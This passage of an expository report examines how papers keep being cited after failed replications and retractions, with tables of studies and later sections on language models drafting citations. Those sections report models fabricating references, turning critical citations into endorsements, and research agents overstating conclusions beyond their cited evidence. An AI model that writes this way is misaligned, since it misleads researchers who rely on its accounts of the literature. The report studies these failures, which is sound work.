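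Coupé and Reed calculated that they could reliably detect a penalty of two citations a year, but not a penalty of one. Close matches are easier to find for rarely cited papers, and the median study in their two best-matched samples had only 6 citations in total in one and 9 in the other when the replication appeared. Even if such a study went on to receive four citations a year, the 14% penalty that Clark and colleagues estimated for psychology would be about half a citation a year, so Coupé and Reed's result does not rule out a penalty of that size.

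The *American Economic Review* study by Ankel-Peters and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covers much more prominent papers. It examined 56 comments from 2010 to 2020, most of which reanalysed the original data or tested the claim on new data. The original papers averaged 74 citations a year after the comment appeared, and for 46 of the 56 the yearly average was higher than before.

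Ankel-Peters and colleagues found no drop in citations large enough to see on a graph. A formal test on 40 of the originals gave a less clear answer. Citation growth slowed significantly for 23, and for five it turned into a significant decline. Citation growth often slows as papers age, so this may have nothing to do with the comments. Citations of the 20 most cited originals followed much the same course as those of other papers from the same journal issues. In the final version of the study, published in 2025, Ankel-Peters and colleagues still conclude that comments do not affect the originals' citations, even when the comments identify substantive problems.

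### How often later papers mention the failure

Even if citations fall by 14% after a failed replication, most continue, so it matters whether the papers that still cite the original study mention the failure. The estimates depend on what the researchers counted.

| Study | Papers cited | What counted as a mention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 8 failed papers from *Nature* and *Science* | Any report of failure or mixed evidence | 15% |
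| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 19 failed psychology papers | Any report of failure or mixed evidence | 12% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 7 failed economics papers | Any report of failure or mixed evidence | 9% |
| Von Hippel | 98 psychology papers, failed or not | A citation of the replication | Under 3% |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | Originals cited in three leading economics journals | A citation of the comment | 20% |
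| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | Originals cited later by their own authors | A citation of the comment | 12% |

The figures from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy average 12%, which is close to the 10% to 15% for critical letters. They had assistants check the relevant passages and counted any mention of contrary evidence. Von Hippel counted only citations of the replication, and he included papers that had replicated successfully, which give a citing author less reason to mention the replication. The psychology project also reported its results in a single article about 100 studies, so an author could easily know of the project without realising it covered a particular paper.

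Citations did not clearly become more likely to acknowledge a failed replication over time. In psychology, the share that did was 10% in 2016, 8% in 2017, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019.

The 20% in the economics journals comes from 41 of 205 references. The rate for economics as a whole is probably much lower, because the comments averaged only 7 citations a year, compared with 74 for the originals. With a citation gap of about 10.6, the overall co-citation share can be at most about 9%. The low figure for the original authors is harder to excuse. They almost certainly knew about the comments, since the journal asks authors to referee comments on their own work, but they cited the comments in only 22 of the 190 later papers in which they cited their originals. Some presumably thought the comment was wrong or unimportant. In the survey, the original authors were much less likely than the commenters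 to say that later papers should cite the comment.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues found that other researchers were similarly reluctant to concede. Most papers that cited the contradicted original studies did not cite the replications. Of those that cited a replication but still treated the original favourably, only about half explicitly defended the original, and the rest gave no reason for discounting the replication.

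## Retracted papers that keep being cited

A retraction, in which a journal or the authors formally withdraw a paper, leaves an author much less room to argue that the study was right than a failed replication does. Journals are supposed to publish a notice giving the reason and to label the paper itself. Yet citations fall by only roughly half after a retraction, and most papers that still cite the work don't mention the retraction.

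### About one passage in twenty

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched the full text of about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. Excluding the year of retraction gave citing authors some time to learn of it, since medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a submission.

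Software then searched each citing sentence and the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and also picked out articles that cited the retraction notice. Hsiao and Schneider read every match themselves, because "withdrawal" can refer to a drug and "retraction" to a nerve cell. If an article acknowledged the retraction anywhere, they counted all its passages about the retracted paper.

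The search found an acknowledgement of the retraction for 722 of the 13,252 passages, or 5.4%. Counting each pair of citing and retracted papers once gives 422 of 9,405, or 4.5%. The search would miss an author who wrote only that a study was fraudulent, so the true share is probably a little higher.

Even authors who mention a retraction don't always reject the finding. Of the 722 passages that mentioned a retraction, 453 cited the retracted paper as related work. One article noted the retraction of a study on a possible cancer biomarker, then added that other evidence supported the same result. Only 62 passages presented the retracted paper as an example of bad science.

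Authors mention retractions far more often when the case is notorious, as earlier counts collected by Hsiao and Schneider show:

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 265 biomedical papers | 4,917 | 4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 200 | 48% |
| Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 72% |

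The Wakefield paper was in the news for years, and many authors cite it because of the damage it did. Hardly anyone outside dentistry hears when an ordinary dentistry paper is retracted.

### A falsified trial, 11 years later

In 2005 a medical journal published a randomised trial in which omega-3 fatty acids appeared to reduce inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because an author had falsified data. Hsiao and Schneider summarise a case study of the trial's later citations, up to 2019. The researchers could check 112 works that cited the trial after its retraction, and only 5 mentioned the retraction. Three of those five were by members of the case study team.

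Of the other 107 works, 44 described the trial's methods or results. The team also checked 152 papers that cited some of these works and found that 23 had possibly repeated the falsified findings, 18 of them through a single review article. These 23 papers are not in the trial's citation count because they did not cite it directly.

The retraction was also easy to overlook. The team searched for the trial's title on 12 websites and databases in 2020, and only four listed the retraction notice above the paper. Google Scholar's default search didn't return the notice at all. Computer science, which is closer to machine learning, has a similar problem. According to *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, only 98 of 120 retracted papers carried a clear label in at least one of their public versions. Someone who saved a copy before the retraction won't see a label on it, and unlabelled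 copies can end up in the training data of language models.

### How far citations fall

Estimates of how much retraction reduces a paper's citations range from almost nothing to about 60%. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a systematic review, reports a figure at the low end. Of 792 cited retracted articles, 238 (30%) had more citations after retraction than before. The periods before and after retraction may differ greatly in length, however. Hsiao and Schneider found that 55% of retractions came within two years of publication, when most papers have had little time to collect citations. The review also treats the continued accumulation of citations as a sign that retraction did not reduce them, but a running total can't fall even if new citations slow.

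Suppose a paper receives 2 citations in its first year and would have received 10 a year after that. A retraction at the end of the first year cuts its later citations to 5 a year. Five years after the retraction, the paper has 25 citations from after it and 2 from before, even though the retraction halved its citation rate.

Comparing equal periods before and after retraction helps show how retraction affects citations. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, citations fell for 240 of 250 papers by this measure. Citations to some of these papers would have fallen with age anyway, so a good estimate also needs a comparison with similar papers that weren't retracted.

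Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second year. Looking only at the later years gives falls of 34% and 53%. The falls are larger when measured against the retracted papers' earlier lead:

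$$1 - \frac{0.66}{1.3} \approx 49\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{0.47}{1.3} \approx 64\%$$

Other studies with comparison papers give similar results. Cor and Sood (2022), in *Propagation of Error*, examined about 3,000 retracted papers from many fields and found that citations fell by nearly 50%. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, cite a 2022 study by Kühberger and others that found a fall of about 60%. These comparisons suggest that retraction removes between half and two thirds of the citations a paper would otherwise have received. Most of the evidence on failed replications in psychology fits a much smaller fall of 5% to 15%.

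Some papers that cite retracted work were finished before the retraction. In Cor and Sood's data, retracted papers received about 34,000 citations after retraction, but only 22,932 of these came a year or more later. Many of the rest probably came from papers already in press. Counting those citations makes retraction look less effective, and publication delays may be one reason Mohasel Arjomandi found a larger fall in citations in the second year than in the first.

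Differences between fields are harder to establish. Sharma and Khurana mention a fall in citations of only 8% for retracted papers by Indian researchers, and a set of 54 radiology papers of which 30 had more citations after retraction than before. These differences could be real, or they could come from before-and-after comparisons like the one in the microRNA review. The journal may also matter, since Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of 304 retracted papers in which citations fell only for papers from the top quarter of journals.

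*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) reports that first authors whose papers were retracted lost standing compared with similar researchers. Critical letters seem to have no such effect.

### What the remaining citations show

Cor and Sood also read a sample of the citing papers. Of the 256 published a year or more after the retraction, 234 (91%) mentioned no problem with the retracted work. Of the 87 published before the retraction or in the same year, 98% mentioned no problem, so retraction made authors only slightly more likely to mention one.

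One of their examples is a 2005 paper reporting that human stem cells can spontaneously turn cancerous in the laboratory. The authors could not replicate their result, and evidence grew that other cells had contaminated such cultures. They retracted the paper in 2010, when it had more than 375 citations. By January 2022 it had been cited over 400 more times, and most of the citing papers expressed no concern about it. Some cited it as a reason to be cautious about stem cell treatments.

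Some citations that don't mention a retraction may be harmless. Cor and Sood read 100 retraction notices and found that 39 gave plagiarism or duplicate publication as a major reason. A copied result can still be true, so citing it credits the wrong person but doesn't necessarily repeat a false claim. Another 51 notices involved serious error or fraud. In *Post retraction citations in context* (2017), Bar-Ilan and Halevi examined 238 documents citing retracted papers and found that most citations were positive whatever the reason for the retraction, including fabricated data. But they chose retracted papers that were still cited often, so their sample probably overstates how well retracted work is received.

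Authors mention retractions less often than weaker criticism. They mention retractions 5% to 9% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for critical letters and about 12% for failed replications. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers counted different things. But authors who learn of a retraction will also often drop the citation altogether, while those who learn of a critical letter may still have good reason to cite the original. The papers that still cite retracted work therefore overrepresent authors who haven't heard about the retraction.

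A rough calculation combines the two effects. Take 100 citations that a paper would have received without a retraction, and assume that 50 of them disappear. If 5.4% to 8.6% of the rest mention the retraction, that is about 3 or 4 citations, and the other 46 or 47 say nothing. Judging awareness by the citations that remain would suggest that hardly anyone knew, although half of the expected citations had gone. (Some may have disappeared for other reasons, such as general doubts about the author.)

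### Do famous papers lose more?

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tests a prediction from a computer model of how news spreads. In the model, people learn of a retraction only if they already believe the original finding. News of a retraction therefore spreads more easily when many people know the finding, so well-known mistakes should be easier to correct.

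Researchers matched 5,256 retracted papers with papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly as many citations up to the year of retraction. They compared the citations both groups received over the next five years. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the further its later citations fell below those of its matches.

Highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction partly because they would have received more. If retraction halves every paper's citations, a paper that would have received 100 loses 50, and one that would have received 4 loses 2. Memon and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio of actual to expected citations. This ratio was lower for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with 1 to 8, but the group in between did not differ significantly from either. In the 2026 version, they point out that the ratio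 has the opposite bias, because a paper expected to receive one citation can easily lose 100% of its citations, while a famous paper almost never will.

Highly cited papers clearly lose a larger number of citations, and probably a somewhat larger share. They also got more attention online around the time of the retraction, as the model predicted. But a famous paper can lose a large share of its citations and still have many. Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retractions, lists the *top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026), and the eighth has been cited more times since its retraction than before it.

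### News coverage and weaker warnings

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did not find the reduction in citations that publicity should produce if authors keep citing retracted papers because they haven't heard about the retractions. From 15,461 retracted papers, the study selected 144 with at least four news mentions after retraction. It matched them with retracted papers that had no news coverage but were similar in field, age, journal, author prominence and time to retraction.

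Citations to the papers in the news rose after retraction, while citations to the others hardly changed. The model's main coefficient is 0.65, so the ratio of the citation rate after retraction to the rate before it was $e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9, times as high for the papers in the news as for the others. Blog posts and posts on X made no significant difference.

Zheng and colleagues compared retracted papers only with each other, so their result doesn't show that retraction fails for well-known papers. They also didn't separate critical citations from approving ones. Judging by the Wakefield and Covid-19 papers, many of the additional citations probably discuss the retraction. The result does show that a paper's citation count can rise because people know the paper is wrong.

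In a 2026 preprint, Studd and others found little evidence that retractions or weaker notices affected citations. They had reported concerns to journals in 2019 about 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. The journals retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and other notices to 41, and left 70 unmarked.

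The notices came an average of five years after publication, and citations to both marked and unmarked papers peaked after 45 to 65 months. Citations to both groups would therefore have started falling at about the time the notices appeared anyway, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. The same researcher also wrote the unmarked papers, so if readers had come to distrust all of this person's work, citations to both groups would have fallen and the comparison would have missed it. The study includes only 23 retractions, so it is weak evidence against the falls of around 50% in the larger studies. It is more informative about expressions of concern and similar notices, which seem easy to miss.

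Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the PubMed study, doubted that the result applies more generally. Studd and others replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

Telling authors directly that they have cited a retracted paper has had limited success too. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that sent emails about 88 articles citing retracted papers. Authors replied about 44 of the articles, and only 11 were corrected. According to work presented at the Peer Review Congress, emailing more of an article's authors brought more replies but no more corrections. Authors who replied but left their article uncorrected knew about the retraction, although some may have decided that the retracted paper made no difference to their conclusions.

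### No comparable mark in machine learning

Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper from the largest machine learning conferences. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2025 guides for NeurIPS reviewers and chairs as evidence. Authors rarely withdraw a paper voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues blame this on conferences being temporary events, whereas a journal has permanent editors who remain responsible for what it has published.

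Conferences can retract papers. Zheng and colleagues' sample of retracted papers contains 1,209 conference papers, and one conference retracted more than 1,200 abstracts in 2011. The largest machine learning conferences could presumably adopt a similar procedure.

A correction would often be enough. One example from Schaeffer and colleagues concerns *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, an influential OpenAI paper on training language models with human ratings. It includes a formula for what happens when a model writes $n$ answers and a second model picks the best. The formula is meant to give the divergence between the chosen answers and the model's usual ones, a measure of how much the selection changes the output:

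$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Later studies used the formula in examining what goes wrong when developers optimise too hard for a reward model. As of 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether the correct values would change those results. A journal could attach a note to the original paper, where people who look up the formula would see it.

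None of the original papers in the three alignment cases has been retracted, and on the evidence so far none would deserve to be, since their critics mostly dispute what the results mean or how useful the methods are. Even a conference with a strict retraction policy would leave these papers in place, so readers would still have to find the critiques themselves.

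## Language models that write citations

When a researcher asks a language model to draft a related-work section, the draft can affect whether the finished paper cites an original paper, its critique or both. In experiments, models write fewer critical citations than people do and tend to cite older, more popular papers. Both tendencies would favour originals over critiques. The effect on published papers is less clear, because authors can change what a model drafts.

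### Filling in the missing sentence

For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025 and removed their citation sentences. They asked six language models to write a replacement for each sentence and name the papers it should cite. The models were given the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, the number of works to cite, and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the missing sentences.

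A separate model then labelled each sentence as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, without seeing which papers it cited.

| Writer | Contrasting citations | Human contrasting sentences that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

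DeepSeek wrote nearly as many contrasting sentences as people did, but often in different places, so the overall shares understate the change. Out of 1,000 sentences, people would write about 193 contrasting ones. DeepSeek would also write a contrasting sentence in about 98 of those places, and in about 74 places where people had written something else.

Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31% of the contrasting sentences became supporting, while only 4% to 8% of the supporting sentences became contrasting. The models were especially uncritical in discussion sections, where authors argue about what results mean. People wrote more contrasting citations there than in their average section, but every model wrote fewer.

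In one paper, the human-written sentence cited a 2024 study to argue that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. GPT-5.1 instead filled the gap with a 2023 paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged in language models, and wrote a sentence endorsing it.

### What this would do to the gap

The models chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people chose for the same kind of citation. This preference was strongest for supporting citations and much weaker for contrasting ones, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. The models favoured older work most when choosing contrasting citations. Those papers were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose, which were only about two years old on average.

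An original paper usually has more citations than its critique and is always older, so a language model that tends to cite popular or older papers cites the original more often and the critique less often. If a model turns a warning about a claim into an endorsement but cites the same paper, the citation gap stays the same and the share of uncritical citations rises.

When a language model cites the original paper instead of its critique, the original gains a citation and the critique loses one. In the invented example from the first section, the original had 400 citations and the critique had 80, a gap of 400/80 = 5, and 20 papers cited only the critique. If a language model had cited the original instead in those 20 papers, the gap would be 420/60 = 7.

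The experiment didn't count citations to critiques, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Its "contrasting" label also covers competing methods and baselines that a paper improves on, so many of the lost sentences were probably comparisons rather than objections.

The labels are also imperfect. Three people checked 90 of the human-written sentences, and the labelling model agreed with their majority on 73%. About a third of the sentences it called contrasting were something else according to the majority, so some of the sentences counted as lost criticism were not critical to begin with. The annotators' majority labels still showed the same shift, with contrasting sentences falling from 26% to 18% when GPT-5.1 rewrote them and supporting ones rising from 37% to 55%.

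Liu and colleagues dropped references they couldn't find in a bibliographic database. These made up 13% of the human references but 18% to 60% of the models' references. In a sample of 100 dropped titles from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were fabricated. Models probably get the titles of famous papers right more often, so dropping these references may exaggerate the models' preference for famous papers.

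Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract hardly changed its share of contrasting citations, so the narrow context isn't the main cause. But even a full paragraph may not show that the author disagrees with a particular study. An author working with a model can mention the disagreement and correct the draft, so the experiment measures only what models write by default. All six models tested are also older than the ones researchers use in late 2026.

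### Models with search tools

Search access does not seem to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the gaps, chosen so that a third of the human sentences were contrasting. Contrasting sentences made up 10.2% of what the model wrote with search and 10.9% of what it wrote without it.

Newer systems also tend to understate disagreement in their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. Language models extracted each report's main conclusions, searched its cited documents for evidence for and against them, and scored how far each conclusion overstated that evidence. Across four sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 25% to 27% of its conclusions, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and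 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

The missing qualifications were in documents the reports cited. A report could therefore raise the co-citation share by citing both an original paper and its critique, and still present the claim as settled. One cause may be that systems don't read everything they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

Models may also fail to cite a critique that is among the papers they are given. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, repeatedly showed eleven models 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120 and let them cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The tenth of the papers that each model cited most often still received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 16% if the model had chosen at random.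 Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers.

Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them gave most of the answers. The models' agreement could partly reflect sound judgement about which papers are useful. The study doesn't report whether critiques were among the neglected papers, but it shows that hiding citation counts would not be enough to spread citations evenly.

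Evidence from actual papers suggests the opposite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' preprints from before and after their abstracts showed signs of model-written text. After the change, they cited works that were about 0.4 years newer on average and slightly less cited, relative to authors who showed no such signs. People who reached papers through Bing's AI search also read less-cited work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports longer and more varied reference lists in papers written with a model's help, but cautions that a broader list isn't necessarily better.

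Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, when many authors probably used models to polish their prose but chose their own references. The people who adopted models may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that biases measured in experiments have already changed the literature.

### Retracted papers in the training data

Models learn about papers from training data, which often includes a paper but not its later correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200, or one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. One would expect this if authors who cite retracted papers seldom mention the retraction.

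The counts are probably about right, but the study has weaknesses. The first check of the title matching failed the standard Gracia had set in advance, although a larger check found 145 of 150 matches correct. A single AI model did nearly all the reading, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

Showing that such data affect models' output is harder. Gracia tested this with errors in European Union laws that the EU had officially corrected. A model trained on legal texts containing the errors was no more likely to prefer the wrong wording than the model it was built from.

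In another of his tests, five models saw the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages side by side and picked the corrected one only 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result suggests that a note attached to a disputed paper could help models as well as human readers. A critique normally has no such link to the paper it disputes, so a model may be trained on both without connecting them.

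Language models can miss even well-publicised retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online. Without web access, the models labelled only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They hardly ever labelled a sound paper as retracted.

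### Chatbots and retracted papers

Online chatbots did better in 2025 but were still unreliable. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, the tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research did so for none.

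The overviews and article lists matter most for an author, because an author who doesn't suspect a retraction won't ask about it. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in two of the 15 cases, and SciSpace, one of the research tools, did so in eight.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in about 60% of those. Grok 3 did so in 32 of 69 such answers. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but mainly because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

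ChatGPT's 60% is far above the 5% to 9% of citations in which human authors acknowledge a retraction. The comparison favors ChatGPT because each question pointed to one specific paper, while an author may cite dozens from memory. But a chatbot that looks up each reference could catch some retractions that authors miss.

Chatbots did badly when asked to find the retracted papers in a whole reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. One researcher wrote 100 of them, half of which had been retracted, and people with the same surname and first initial wrote the other 32. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of the researcher's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by the others, so they may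 have judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

Critiques should be harder for chatbots to handle than retractions. A paper is either retracted or not, and an official notice records the retraction. But a chatbot that finds a critique still has to work out which claim it affects and whether the original authors have answered it.

### Finding critiques that authors miss

Models with search could also narrow the gap, because a model can look for objections to every reference in a draft.

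Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that automated research will tend to favor the hypothesis being tested, because a search brings up papers that support it, the model writes a confident summary, and an automated reviewer rewards the confidence. Chauhan multiplies assumed effects for the three stages, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2, to get an overall bias of about 2.2. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody measured the three effects in a working system.

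The search stage may not always favour supporting papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a test with 279 scientific claims, in which an existing search system found 34% of the known supporting papers and 47% of the contradicting ones. The paper's new system found 76% and 68%, respectively. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run the more direct test of giving a model an original paper, such as the one on contrast-consistent search, and checking whether it finds and cites the critique.

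Models can also look for faults that nobody has published. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best automated checkers went from detecting about 30% of the errors in a test set of policy studies to 99% in roughly eighteen months. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five were real.

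Detecting nearly every error is less useful if the checker also raises many false alarms. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many were the AI's own mistakes, which experts spotted quickly. In the first on the list, the AI had objected to a claim that simulations match observations. An astrophysicist thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Citing the list as a refutation of that paper would have added an error to the literature.

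Checks that involve running something may be more dependable. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) describes AI agents that were asked to reproduce published results in computational physics but were not asked to criticise them. The agents raised 88 substantive concerns about the papers, 85 of them only after running a calculation. A model that reads a paper just to cite it would probably miss most such problems.
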